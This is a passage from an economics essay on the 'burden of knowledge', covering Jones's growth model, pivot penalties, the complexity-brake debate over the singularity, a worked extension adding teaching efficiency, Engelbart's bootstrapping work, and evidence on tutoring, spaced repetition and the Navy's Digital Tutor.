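|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 2.83 | 0.35 | 3 |

After productivity has risen eightfold, innovators know nearly three times as much as their predecessors did, but only about a third of their field. In the model, teams grow because putting any idea into practice requires all the knowledge in the field.

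Differences in depth between fields have a different effect, because people can choose which field to enter. A deep field has more to learn, so fewer people enter it, and those who do face less competition for ideas. People keep moving until innovators earn the same in every field. Since everyone in a generation then spends the same share of the same income on study, they all study equally, and an innovator in a field twice as deep masters half as large a share of it. This matches the patent records, where age was nearly the same across fields but team size and the rate of switching fields varied.

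In this model, study costs people a sum of money at the start of life, but the age figures measure time. Jones says that in a more general version, which counts the years of study, the predictions about behaviour are the same and growth slows further because careers get shorter.

### What narrower expertise does to growth

Growth in the model is the sum of everyone's ideas. Jones's formula for the long-run growth rate of productivity, g, is

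g = (1 − c) × n / [1 − a + s × (d − 1/e)]

The three new symbols are:

- n, the growth rate of the population, and so of the number of innovators;
- c, the effect of crowding, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which is larger when innovators in the same specialty duplicate more of each other's work;
- a, the percentage change in an innovator's flow of ideas when technology advances by 1 per cent and her breadth stays the same. It is positive if new technology makes further discoveries easier and negative if earlier researchers have already taken the best ideas.

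The last term of the formula, s × (d − 1/e), is the slowing effect of narrowing. It is the speed at which breadth falls multiplied by the importance of breadth for having ideas. If population grows by 1 per cent a year, there is no crowding, and a is 0.5, productivity would grow by 2 per cent a year with no loss of breadth. With the values from the table and s set at 1, the last term is 0.5, which doubles the bottom of the fraction from 0.5 to 1 and cuts growth to 1 per cent a year.

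These numbers are invented. Jones showed that expertise was narrowing and gave a reason why this would slow growth, but he did not estimate s, so he could not say how much it had slowed growth. The formula also makes it hard to separate the burden from the more familiar idea that discoveries are running out, because a lower value of a and a greater loss from narrowing affect growth in the same way. Jones suggested that the burden might explain this "fishing out" or operate alongside it.

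The growth rate in this model is constant and depends on a growing supply of innovators, so if n is zero, g is zero. Jones used this to explain why productivity growth stayed roughly flat in the twentieth century while the number of researchers rose enormously. For growth to speed up, a would have to exceed 1 by more than enough to offset innovators' narrowing expertise, so that each doubling of technology more than doubled what an innovator produces. Jones ruled this out by assumption because he was looking for a steady rate of growth. He saw no sign of it in the twentieth-century figures either, but he allowed that such opportunities might open up later.

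He said the slowdown might also be avoided if a scientific revolution simplified what people have to learn, or if teachers found ways to pass knowledge on faster than it accumulates.

### What happens to people who change fields?

If the burden of knowledge is growing, moving into a new area should be getting harder. In a 2025 *Nature* study of millions of papers and patents, Hill and colleagues, including Jones, found that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact the new work had. They found that this "pivot penalty" had grown over five decades.

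A burden of knowledge would produce such a penalty, but so could other things. Established scientists who change fields also leave behind their reputation and a network of colleagues who read and cite their work. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) partly avoids this problem by studying applicants to doctoral programmes, who have little reputation to lose. Those who applied in a different discipline still did worse. Among those who enrolled, the switchers were less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptionally influential work, so there was no sign that a few outstanding switchers made up for the rest.

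The same research found tentative evidence that the admissions penalty shrank by about three quarters when one of the applicant's referees published in the new discipline. A referee's letter does not teach the applicant anything, so much of the admissions penalty probably reflects what the committee believes about outsiders. Such beliefs explain the lower graduation rate less easily, although switchers may also get less help once they arrive.

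Moving between fields looks much better over a whole career. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) covers 49 million publications by 3 million scientists between 1900 and 2020. Scientists who kept exploring across fields kept producing innovative work throughout their careers, while those who stayed specialised showed the familiar decline with age. This does not directly contradict the pivot penalty, because a researcher's first papers in a new field may do badly while what she learns there helps her twenty years later. Unusually able or well-funded scientists may also be the ones who can keep moving, in which case moving is not what keeps them innovative. But the finding does suggest that specialisation, the usual way of coping with the burden of knowledge, makes scientists less innovative late in their careers. Jones's model leaves out this effect because it fixes each person's ability to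 have ideas at the level of their early education.

The most direct recent test of narrowing gives less support to Jones. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) examined nearly 48,000 articles published in six fields between 2010 and 2025. For a sample of these articles, it also traced the earlier publications of one randomly chosen author. The average team grew by about 37 per cent between 2010 and 2022, and in engineering it grew from 2.34 authors in 2010–2014 to 4.00 in 2023–2025. The topics within each paper became slightly closer together, but individual authors did not become narrower. The range of topics in their previous five years of work was slightly wider in 2019–2022 than in 2010–2014, by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the data were also consistent with no change.

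The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. Jones's breadth is the share of a field's knowledge that one person masters, whereas Nee and colleagues measured how far apart the topics of a person's papers were. Someone can publish on topics as far apart as before and know a smaller part of each. Larger teams also make breadth harder to measure from papers, because a paper that needed a statistician, a chemist and a physician counts towards the breadth of all three. Jones limited his own test to inventors working alone for this reason. The recent data clearly support the growth of teams, but whether individual scientists have become narrower since 2010 remains open.

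Depth still seems to help. In the same study, authors with one standard deviation more prior work in a paper's own subfield scored about 8 per cent higher on a field-adjusted measure of citations, while the gain from breadth was too small to distinguish from zero. If breadth does little for the quality of ideas, s in Jones's formula is small, and narrowing slows discovery less than the argument assumes. Citations are an imperfect test, though, since specialists tend to have more colleagues in the same subfield to cite them.

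### Could institutions be to blame?

*The Burden of Knowledge and the Changing Landscape of Innovation* (2026), a critical review of Jones's work on age, concludes that the burden of knowledge is a compelling but partial explanation. It questions how he measured the trend, how far his findings generalise and whether the trend might have another cause.

One rival explanation is that universities and funding bodies have become worse at their jobs. If committees prefer safe projects by people they already know, young scientists wait longer for independence and have good reason to stay in one area. If applicants increase faster than posts, employers can ask for another degree or another temporary position, whether or not the work requires it. Scientists would then be older and more specialised, and papers would have more authors, even if the amount scientists needed to know had not changed. The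 distinction matters because reforming a grant committee is probably easier than reversing the growth of knowledge.

Jones's patent data count against a purely academic version of the institutional account. Age at first invention and team size also rose among inventors who worked in companies, in government or for themselves, few of whom depended on research grants. But company engineers go through universities too, so needlessly long doctorates would delay them as well. The differences between fields are harder to explain this way, because the institutional account gives no obvious reason why teams should be larger, and inventors less likely to switch fields, where patents build on more earlier patents.

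Easier communication could also explain narrower expertise and larger teams quite well. If it becomes easier to work with a specialist in another city, people can specialise and collaborate more, which would be a gain. On its own, though, this does not explain why people also take longer to start, since someone who needs to know less of a field should be able to finish training sooner. Jones considered the combination of longer training and narrower expertise the strongest evidence that the frontier had moved further away, because otherwise longer education ought to make people broader.

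### The complexity brake

Three years after Jones's paper, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made a related argument against the singularity in *MIT Technology Review*. They were replying to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had used long-run exponential trends in technology to forecast a singularity by about 2045. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quoted in his blog post *The Complexity Brake*, Allen and Greaves argued that as scientists understand a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it. Their main example was the brain, where closer study keeps revealing more variation between individual structures. Kling thought the same applied to cancer and macroeconomics, where people make a lot of progress until growing complexity slows them down.

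Jones argues that a person needs more preparation to reach the next idea, even if that idea is no harder than the last, whereas Allen and Greaves argue that the next level of the subject is itself more complicated. Both could be true of the brain, and a neuroscientist would experience them in much the same way.

Allen and Greaves used the brake to argue that superhuman machines were a long way off. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, summarises their reasoning in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that better hardware needs better software, which could come from understanding the brain in detail, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. They expected all three to be too slow for 2045, because the brake holds back AI research as well as neuroscience. AI Impacts objected that the argument was only qualitative. Slow progress does not rule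 out a particular date without estimates of how fast research is moving and how far it has to go.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) replied within days to Allen and Greaves's claim that his laws of progress would "work until they don't". He said they were confusing one technology with a longer trend. Engineers in the 1950s could not go on shrinking vacuum tubes for ever, but as they approached the limit, the pressure to find a replacement grew and they found one. He compared his law to thermodynamics, in which nobody can predict the path of a single molecule but the whole gas behaves very regularly. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces long extracts from both sides.

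The vacuum tube example shows that obstacles need not stop a trend. But "pressure" here means more people and money, and Jones's model also produces steady progress from an ever-growing research effort. The example would therefore count against the idea that growing knowledge slows discovery only if the effort needed had not gone up.

Kurzweil also denied that the brain could be as complicated as Allen and Greaves supposed. The genome specifies the brain's design in what he estimated to be only tens of millions of bytes, so most of its around 100 trillion connections must follow repeated patterns. This limits how much there is to find out about the brain's initial design, but a short description can still be hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, and people still spend their lives studying the game. His point about AI was stronger. Much of the field had advanced without a detailed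 understanding of the brain and has continued to do so, which means the difficulties that slowed neuroscience did not hold back AI.

That answer is less useful for IA, because a researcher has to understand her subject to judge what is true in it, whereas an AI system can become more capable without anybody understanding how it works. The anonymous 2011 blog post sided mainly with Allen and concluded that "a much smarter breed of human" would have to come before a singularity. If so, the singularity requires amplification, and amplification has to overcome the brake by itself.

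### Do new theories shorten the climb?

The burden argument assumes that knowledge piles up, but sometimes new knowledge replaces the old. For centuries European astronomers used Ptolemy's system, in which the planets move on circles upon circles around the earth, and learning enough to improve it could take a lifetime. After astronomers put the sun at the centre and replaced the circles with ellipses, a student could learn a better theory in much less time and ignore most of the old one. Chemists no longer study alchemy, and a line of algebra can express what Greek geometers needed a paragraph for. If this happens often enough, knowledge can advance without researchers needing longer to reach the frontier.

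There are two good replies. The first is that few theories are discarded as thoroughly as Ptolemy's. Relativity showed that Newton's mechanics is only an approximation, but students still learn Newton first, because his mechanics is accurate for most purposes and Einstein's theory is harder to follow without it. Relativity therefore added to what a physicist has to learn. The second is that replacing a theory saves time mainly for later students. The scientist who overturns it usually has to master it, both to see what is wrong with it and to persuade others who know it well. Copernicus knew Ptolemy's astronomy thoroughly and still used small epicycles in his own system, which Kepler eliminated more than sixty years later.

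Readers of Kling's post disagreed about Newton in much the same way. One wrote that the world had been hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Another answered that he had revealed complexity nobody had known about. Both have a point. Newton's laws reduced what a student had to learn about the motion of the planets, but they also opened up problems that mathematicians spent centuries on, such as how three bodies move under one another's gravity. A simplification lowers the depth of existing knowledge but often starts a new round of growth, so a single revolution would give only temporary relief. To offset the burden permanently, simplifications would have to keep coming about as fast as new knowledge accumulates.

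Another objection is that researchers do not need to learn most of what their work depends on. A biologist can use an electron microscope without being able to build one, and a programmer can write an application without knowing how processors are made. Relying on other people's expertise in this way is also specialisation, but it speeds up research. This is a strong point about the growth of knowledge in general, because it makes the total stock a poor guide to how much any one person must study. In Jones's terms, depth would grow more slowly than the stock, and d would be smaller.

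Packaged tools do not make the burden disappear, because his inventors had them too. They had better instruments and computers in 1999 than in 1975, yet they still began later and switched fields less often. A packaged tool saves the most study when its user can trust the result without checking it. A biologist who sees something unexpected in the microscope has to decide whether it is a discovery or a fault in how she prepared the sample, and to do that she needs some of the knowledge the tool was supposed to save her from learning.

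## How much would learning have to improve to keep progress accelerating?

If researchers must still learn some things themselves, even with better tools, they have to learn them faster. *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis*, a short story that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2017, offers a simple calculation of how much faster. A soldier asks a guild of alchemists to leave their studies for a few weeks to save a dying prince. One alchemist explains why they refuse, using architecture as an example.

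### The 700-year ceiling

The alchemist imagines a science with two strict rules. Nobody can add to it before mastering everything already known, and nobody can share the work with a colleague. Learning something takes a tenth of the time it took to discover. The first architect has nobody to learn from, so he researches for the whole of a 70-year life and writes a book. The second reads the book in 7 years, researches for 63 and leaves behind 133 years' worth of research. The third needs 13.3 years to read all that, which leaves 56.7 for research and makes a total of 189.7. (The story gives 66.7 and 200, which is a slip.)

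Let k be how many times faster people learn than they discover, and L the length of a life in years. After n scholars, the stock of knowledge, measured in years of research, is

K = k × L × (1 − (1 − 1/k)^n)

The term in the outer brackets approaches 1, so knowledge approaches k × L but never reaches it. With k at 10 and L at 70, the ceiling is 700 years. At that point, reading what is known would take all 70 years of a scholar's life, leaving no time to add to it. The table compares this case with one in which textbooks teach twice as fast.

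| Scholar | Knowledge left behind, k = 10 | Years left for research, k = 10 | Knowledge left behind, k = 20 | Years left for research, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2nd | 133 | 63 | 136.5 | 66.5 |
| 10th | 456 | 27 | 562 | 44 |
| 22nd | 631 | 8 | 947 | 24 |
| 50th | 696 | 0.4 | 1,292 | 6 |

Better textbooks double the ceiling to 1,400 years. They barely help the second scholar, who has little to read, but they give the 22nd scholar 24 years of research instead of 8. Faster learning therefore helps most in old, deep subjects, so a trial of a teaching method on beginners could miss most of its value to research.

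In the story, editors produce the better textbooks by studying a master's notes to find clearer explanations, analogies and diagrams. Editors can only improve what they understand, so the fewest people live long enough to rewrite the newest and hardest material. The alchemist supposes that editing is itself a skill, with its own masters and its own limit. Teachers could train better teachers, but he thinks teaching people to teach is much the same art as teaching, so adding further levels would gain little. If he is right, k can rise a long way but not for ever.

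The ceiling disappears only if k keeps rising. Suppose every scholar after the first studies for 20 years and researches for 50. The 22nd scholar has to absorb 1,070 years of research in 20 years, so learning has to be more than 50 times as fast as discovery. Each scholar still adds the same 50 years' worth, which is a 42 per cent increase for the third scholar and less than 5 per cent for the 22nd. Even if people could learn everything instantly, each would add only 70 years' worth, so faster learning can remove the ceiling but cannot by itself produce steady percentage growth. Steady growth also requires more researchers or a higher yield from each year of research.

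### Which assumptions create the ceiling?

The alchemist concedes that architecture does not really follow his rules, since architects can make discoveries before mastering the whole field, and one can work on walls while another works on windows. Relaxing each rule separately shows how much the limit depends on it.

Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, modeled researchers who still have to catch up but can do so in a single step. Each researcher has a level of knowledge and acts at random moments, on average once per unit of time. Researchers at the top level move up by one, and everyone else copies the leader's level, however far behind they are. Knowledge then grows without a ceiling, so the ceiling in the story comes from study time that lengthens as knowledge grows.

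Larger communities still have diminishing returns, with speed rising only as the square root of size. A community of 100 researchers advances about 8 levels per unit of time, and one of 10,000 advances about 80. The share of actions that are innovations falls from roughly 8 in 100 in the smaller community to fewer than 1 in 100 in the larger, because the leaders move so fast that everyone else is nearly always catching up.

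In a second version of the model, nobody knows who is ahead, and each researcher either tries something new or consults a colleague picked at random. Progress then has a maximum speed, however many people join. By Nunn and colleagues' formulas, two researchers do best if they spend about 95 per cent of their time innovating, while a very large community does best at about 72 per cent and moves only about 1.4 times as fast as one person working alone. Real researchers know more about who is ahead, but finding the right colleague or paper still takes time and effort, which search tools can reduce.

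Dividing the field into specialties also raises the ceiling. Ten specialties with the same teaching speed would have a combined ceiling of 7,000 years, and there would be no limit if specialists could keep dividing their subjects forever. One reader commenting on the story thought the difficulty would then move to the borders between specialties, since someone has to carry ideas across them. Ten specialties form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Most pairs probably have little to offer each other, but nobody knows in advance which are the exceptions.

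Knowledge may also be more like a disc than a ladder, with students starting at the centre and researchers working at the edge. If the disc's area quadruples, the distance to the edge only doubles. The edge also doubles in length, leaving room for twice as many specialists, each covering half as large a share of it. This fits Jones's patent records quite well, in which inventors started somewhat later and switched fields less often.

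The simplest objection to the story is that real progress has not slowed almost to a halt. According to Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870 and is now 18 to 20 times higher. Advances also help one another in ways the story leaves out. Better ways of storing information improve schooling, better schooling produces more engineers, and some of those engineers improve the storage. This is a good reason to reject a fixed k, but it is weaker evidence for acceleration, because the growth rate has not risen.

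### Adding better teaching to Jones's model

Jones's growth model already includes specialists and a growing number of researchers, so it is better suited to estimating what teaching could do. Jones wrote in 2008 that improvements in passing on knowledge "could potentially overcome growth in the knowledge stock". He mentioned teacher pay and curriculum design as policies that affect how well knowledge is passed on, and he thought the rate of transfer probably had physiological limits. His equations do not include teaching. The extension below, which he did not publish, uses invented numbers as an illustration.

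In his model, an innovator pays (b × D)^e to learn a share b of a field of depth D. Let T stand for teaching efficiency, the amount of established knowledge a person can absorb per unit of study effort. If T doubles, she can learn twice as much for the same cost, so the cost of study becomes

E = (b × D / T)^e

She still spends the same share of her lifetime earnings on study, so without better teaching her breadth would change by (1/e − d) × g per cent a year, as before, where g is the growth rate of productivity. Better teaching adds gT, the yearly growth of T. Jones's formula for growth then gains one term at the top:

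g = [(1 − c) × n + s × gT] / [1 − a + s × (d − 1/e)]

As before, c stands for crowding, n for growth in the number of innovators, a for the help that existing technology gives to new discoveries, and s for the payoff from breadth. Setting c at 0.35, n at 4 per cent, a at 0.2, s at 0.5, d at 1.5 and e at 2 gives growth of 2 per cent a year with no improvement in teaching. Many other sets of values would give the same result. The value of n is much higher than any rich country's population growth because it represents a research workforce that grows faster than the population, as it did in the twentieth century. That cannot continue indefinitely.

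| Yearly improvement in teaching | Long-run growth | Yearly change in breadth | Time needed after 50 years to teach what takes ten years today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | −2% | 10 years |
| 1.3% | 2.5% | −1.2% | 5.2 years |
| 2.6% | 3% | −0.4% | 2.8 years |
| 3.25% | 3.25% | None | 2 years |

Teaching that improves by 1.3 per cent a year therefore raises growth by half a percentage point and cuts the time productivity takes to double from 35 years to 28. That is a large gain, but few activities that depend on human attention improve that fast every year for decades. Innovators' expertise still narrows, but more slowly. In the last row, teaching improves just fast enough to keep up with the deepening field, so each generation masters as large a share of it as the one before.

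Growth is steady in every row. For growth to keep accelerating, teaching has to improve at an ever faster rate. In this example, each extra half point of growth requires that rate to rise by another 1.3 points.

A single improvement in learning would speed up growth only temporarily. Suppose a new method doubles T and no further improvement follows. New innovators learn twice as much and have about 41 per cent more ideas, so growth speeds up as they replace older ones. But higher productivity also makes the field deeper, and the growth rate falls back to 2 per cent. Productivity ends up about 31 per cent above its old path, roughly the level it would otherwise have reached 13 years later. Such a method would be very valuable but would not lead to a singularity.

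Teaching would also have to improve faster if the supply of researchers stopped growing. With n at zero and everything else unchanged, it would have to improve by 5.2 per cent a year just to keep growth at 2 per cent.

Physiological limits would matter sooner or later. After two centuries of improvement at 1.3 per cent a year, a course that now takes ten years would take nine months, and at some point students would be covering the material faster than anyone can read it. In his 2026 talk, Jones quoted Einstein's 1932 remark that "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited". Simpler theories could delay the limit by leaving less to read. Another difficulty is that some skills depend more on practice than on reading. The soldier in the story knows Caesar's histories almost by heart but recognises that he is still no Caesar. A general learns to see which line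 is about to break mostly through practice, and a better book may do little to speed that up.

### When would better teaching run away?

Teaching might improve because technology does, through cheaper books, better diagrams or software that adapts to the student. Suppose T rises by t per cent whenever productivity rises by 1 per cent. Then gT equals t × g, and with the same values the formula becomes, in per cent a year,

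g = 2.6 / (1.3 − 0.5 × t)

When t is below 2.6, the feedback makes growth faster but leaves it steady. Growth is 3.25 per cent when t is 1, nearly 9 per cent when t is 2, and 52 per cent when t is 2.5. At 2.6 the denominator of the fraction is zero. At that value and above, no steady rate exists, because each gain in productivity improves teaching enough to produce a larger gain.

A value of 2.6 is very demanding, because it means that teaching becomes about six times as efficient each time productivity doubles. If US productivity has risen 18-fold since 1870, a t of 1 implies that teachers can now teach in about five months what took eight years then. A t of 2.6 implies that they can do it in under two days. The second claim is plainly false, and the first would be hard to defend.

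The threshold depends heavily on s, which Jones never estimated. In general it is (1 − a)/s + d − 1/e, so it would fall to 1.8 if s were 1 and rise to 9 if s were 0.1. Results from the recent study of nearly 48,000 articles tentatively suggest that s is small, which would put the threshold far out of reach.

In this example, the formula also has breadth rising from one generation to the next when t is greater than 1, even though nobody can master more than the whole of a field. Jones allowed breadth to pass that point mainly for mathematical convenience, arguing that people understand material better on a second reading. If there is nothing more to gain after mastering the whole field, growth settles at 3.25 per cent however good teaching becomes. An innovator who started with a tenth of her field would have about three times as many ideas once she knew all of it. That could mean decades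 of rapid growth, but it could happen only once. Faster study would also lengthen careers, but at most by the years now spent studying.

Better teaching alone therefore probably cannot cause a runaway, even on favourable assumptions. It can offset the burden of knowledge, but a runaway would then depend on how much each discovery makes the next one easier (*a*).

The threshold is different in other models. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) describes an economy in which ideas become harder to check as they multiply. With the research workforce and the general level of technology held fixed, growth is constant only if the production of ideas exactly balances the burden of checking them. If production is slightly higher, growth accelerates without limit, and if it is slightly lower, knowledge stagnates or declines. In the extended version of Jones's model, by contrast,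 growth is steady for every value of t from 0 up to 2.6. The thresholds differ because the models make different assumptions about how strongly existing knowledge produces more knowledge. Economists have found this effect hard to measure, so neither threshold is a forecast.

Faster absorption may also have a drawback that T leaves out. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, modelled AI that condenses existing knowledge for people to recombine into new ideas. The condensed version is easier to take in, but it may omit something that later turns out to matter. In their model, AI speeds up innovation when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant, but in between, faster progress in AI slows innovation down. Any good textbook could have the same drawback, since its author has to decide what to leave out.

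### Engelbart's attempt to build the feedback

Douglas Engelbart tried to create this kind of feedback deliberately, using tools and methods of work as well as training. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force, he argued that intelligence was probably not the limit on most people's effectiveness. He saw no particular reason why a concerted effort could not improve their effectiveness as much as personal travel had improved since the days of horses and sailing boats.

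Engelbart treated a working person as part of a system, which he called H-LAM/T (a human using language, artefacts and methodology in which he is trained). He at first rejected Ashby's phrase "intelligence amplifier" because he did not expect to make anyone more intelligent. He later accepted it because he thought the whole system would show more intelligence than an unaided person could.

Engelbart expected one small improvement to make others worthwhile, because the parts of the system depend on one another. His example was an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that could read printed lines and type them out again, so that a writer could assemble a new draft from pieces of old ones, much like copying and pasting in a word processor. He thought that if people could revise more easily, they would manage more complicated trains of thought and keep more elaborate files, and would then find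 uses for tools that had not been worth having before.

To test how far thinking depends on such tools, he fastened a pencil to a brick and compared writing with it to ordinary handwriting and typing. The brick was slower and less precise to write with, anyone in a hurry had to write larger, and copying a passage twice tired the hand and arm. He suggested that if people had only ever had pencils like this, they would have kept fewer records, done less calculation and written down fewer long arguments, and society would have developed differently.

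The brick is convincing evidence that a bad tool can hold thinking back, but much weaker evidence that a tool better than the pencil would improve thinking by a similar amount. Once people can write as fast as they have ideas, having the ideas becomes the slow part, and a faster pen helps very little.

To get this feedback, Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers, mainly because the researchers would be writing programs themselves, so anything that helped programmers would help them build the next tool. He called this the "basic regenerative feature" of the plan. Programmers also already worked with computers, and it is fairly easy to check whether a program works. Four to six people would improve their own programming, taking the quickest gains first and using them to get the harder ones. He thought any real progress would be obvious without careful measurement, and that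 they should bring in more formal methods only if nothing was obvious after a year or so.

He later called the strategy bootstrapping and divided an organisation's work into three levels. In *An ABC Model for Bootstrapping Collective IQ*, the Doug Engelbart Institute's account of the scheme, level A is the organisation's main work, such as making mousetraps or writing laws, level B is improving how it does that work, and level C is improving how it does level B. The alchemist's architects, teachers and teachers of teachers have almost the same structure. Engelbart was more hopeful than the alchemist about the third level, but neither had a figure for how much an improvement there would speed up the levels below it. Whether bootstrapping leads to acceleration depends on that figure.

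Engelbart was also willing to consider tools that took years of special training, at least in some situations. Such a tool adds to the burden of knowledge before reducing it, and is worth learning only for people who will use it for a long time.

Engelbart got the chance to try his ideas when Licklider, then directing computer research at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, began funding him in early 1963. His group at the Stanford Research Institute, which became the Augmentation Research Center, built the oN-Line System (NLS) and used it to write their own software and documents. In December 1968 they demonstrated it for 90 minutes at a computer conference in San Francisco, showing the mouse, linked documents, on-screen editing and live video conferencing. In a few years, a small group had developed much of what people would use computers for decades later.

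The loop did not lead to runaway progress. From about 1970 several researchers left, many of them for Xerox's new laboratory in Palo Alto, partly because they preferred personal computers to the shared central machine that Engelbart wanted. Military and NASA funding shrank, and in 1977 the institute sold NLS to Tymshare, which marketed it as office software and had little interest in further research. Engelbart retired in 1986 from McDonnell Douglas, the aerospace company that had bought Tymshare two years earlier.

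Engelbart's laboratory is a poor test of whether bootstrapping can work, because money problems and staff disagreements cut it short, and nobody had measured whether each round of tools made the next one quicker to build. The slow spread of its ideas is more informative. Engelbart had warned in 1962 that getting people to accept the new techniques might become the most critical problem. *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence* (Engelbart and Ruilifson, 1999) records that the forecaster Paul Saffo introduced Engelbart at Stanford in December 1998, thirty years after the demonstration, and said the industry still had not worked out how to use ideas from that time. If each improvement takes thirty years to reach the people who could build on it, the feedback is slow even when every improvement is large. In *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (2003), Engelbart was still arguing that investors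 in innovation were short-sighted and asking them to fund the ability to improve itself.

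## How much do tutoring and study methods speed up learning?

Engelbart expected real progress to be obvious without careful measurement. Progress in teaching seldom is, because pupils' results differ by much more than most teaching methods change them. Researchers therefore report an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual results spread. If a test has an average of 60 and an SD of 10, and pupils who learn by a new method average 63, the effect size is 0.3 SD. That is enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile. An effect of 1 SD would move the same pupil to the 84th percentile, and 2 SD to the 98th.

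An effect size does not tell us how much time a method saves unless we also know how much people normally learn in a year, which varies a great deal. *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research* (Carolyn Hill and colleagues, 2008) reports that in American test data, a year adds more than 1 SD to a six-year-old's mathematics score but only about 0.3 SD to a 13-year-old's. An effect of 0.3 SD therefore equals about three months of learning at age six and about a year at 13. Effect sizes also depend on the test, since an exam on exactly what the lessons covered will show a bigger effect than a general one.

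The burden of knowledge is a problem of time, so the most useful figure would be how many hours people need to study to reach a given level. Few trials report this. Most keep the hours roughly fixed and compare final scores.

### Bloom's two sigmas

In *The 2 Sigma Problem*, the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom (1984) reported that the average tutored pupil did about 2 standard deviations (SD, or sigma) better than the average pupil in an ordinary class. Two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, had randomly assigned pupils in the fourth, fifth and eighth grades to three ways of learning probability or map-making, over 11 lessons in three weeks. Some pupils learned in ordinary classes of about 30. Others had classes of the same size but used "mastery learning", in which pupils who fell short on a test did corrective work and then took another version of it. The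 rest had the same kind of tests and corrections, but with a tutor to themselves or shared with one or two others. The mastery classes finished about 1 SD ahead of the ordinary ones.

Bloom thought most societies could not afford a tutor for every child, so his "problem" was to find a way of teaching groups that worked as well as individual tutoring.

Later reviewers found much smaller effects from tutoring. Part of the explanation is that the tutored pupils in the earlier research had to meet a higher standard. Kurt VanLehn (2011), in *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems*, noted that they needed 90 per cent on each test before moving on, while the mastery classes needed only 80 per cent. Both groups also spent extra time on corrections. Higher standards and more practice help pupils learn, but a class can have them without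 tutors, and extra study time doesn't help someone reach the frontier sooner. VanLehn's review estimated an average effect of 0.79 SD for human tutoring and 0.76 SD for software that followed each step of a pupil's working.

Effects shrink again in ordinary schools. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, put the average effect of tutoring across randomised evaluations at roughly 0.3 SD, which is still among the largest effects of anything schools do. Matthew Kraft and colleagues (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, analysed 265 trials and found that effects on standardised tests in large American programmes were a third to a half as large as those in the full set.

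Tutoring software follows the same pattern. James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher's *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) reports a median effect of 0.66 SD across 50 evaluations. The average was 0.73 SD on tests written by the developers or teachers, but only 0.13 SD on standardised ones. Oreopoulos and Low give a range of 0.05 to 0.20 SD for field trials of mathematics practice software. Bloom's experiments used short courses and purpose-made tests, which tend to produce large effects.

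Even 0.3 SD a year would be a big gain for a 13-year-old, roughly doubling a normal year's progress. It would do less for someone further along. Doctoral students work closely with a supervisor, so the last stage of reaching the research frontier already includes a good deal of tutoring. More would take time from the few people who know enough to provide it, most of whom are researchers.

### Remembering more of what one studies

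Spaced repetition and self-testing need no tutor. Spaced repetition means reviewing material at intervals, often increasing ones, instead of all at once, and self-testing means trying to recall an answer before looking it up.

Jeffrey Karpicke and Henry Roediger (2008), in *The Critical Importance of Retrieval for Learning*, tested how much of the benefit comes from recall. College students learned 40 Swahili words with their English meanings in alternating rounds of study and testing. Once a student had recalled a word correctly, the researchers either kept it in every round, stopped showing it in the study rounds, stopped testing it, or dropped it altogether. All the groups had learned nearly the whole list by the end of the session. A week later, students who had kept being tested remembered about 80 per cent of the words, whether or not they had kept studying them. Students who had stopped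 being tested remembered about a third, and further study had barely helped. Every group had predicted that it would remember about half, so the students had not noticed which method was working.

A similar idea works for skills, not only for easy cases like word lists. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, Doug Rohrer and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 54 seventh-grade classes to one of two kinds of worksheet for about four months. One kind grouped problems of the same type. The other mixed the types, which spaced out the practice on each one and made pupils decide which method a problem needed. On a surprise test a month after a final review, the classes that had done mixed practice scored 61 per cent and the others 38 per cent, an effect of 0.83 SD. The mixed worksheets probably took longer, so some of the gain may come from extra practice time.

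These effects are large for something that costs almost nothing. They matter at the frontier because a researcher who forgets less has less to relearn. But most of the work in an advanced subject is understanding it for the first time, which review does not speed up. If facts and routine skills took up a third of a student's time, and better review halved that part, the whole course would be a sixth shorter, which would still be well worth having. Even an effective, inexpensive method can go more than a century without becoming normal practice. Hermann Ebbinghaus described the benefit of spacing in 1885, and most textbooks still group similar problems together.

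### The Digital Tutor

The strongest evidence that people can become experts much faster comes from the US Navy. Around 2010, the agency that had funded Engelbart, by then called DARPA, paid the company Acuitus to build the Digital Tutor, software for training information systems technicians, the sailors who keep ships' computers and networks running. The developers first studied expert human tutors at work. The software gave sailors faults to fix on working computer systems, tracked what they did, and asked questions or gave hints when they got stuck.

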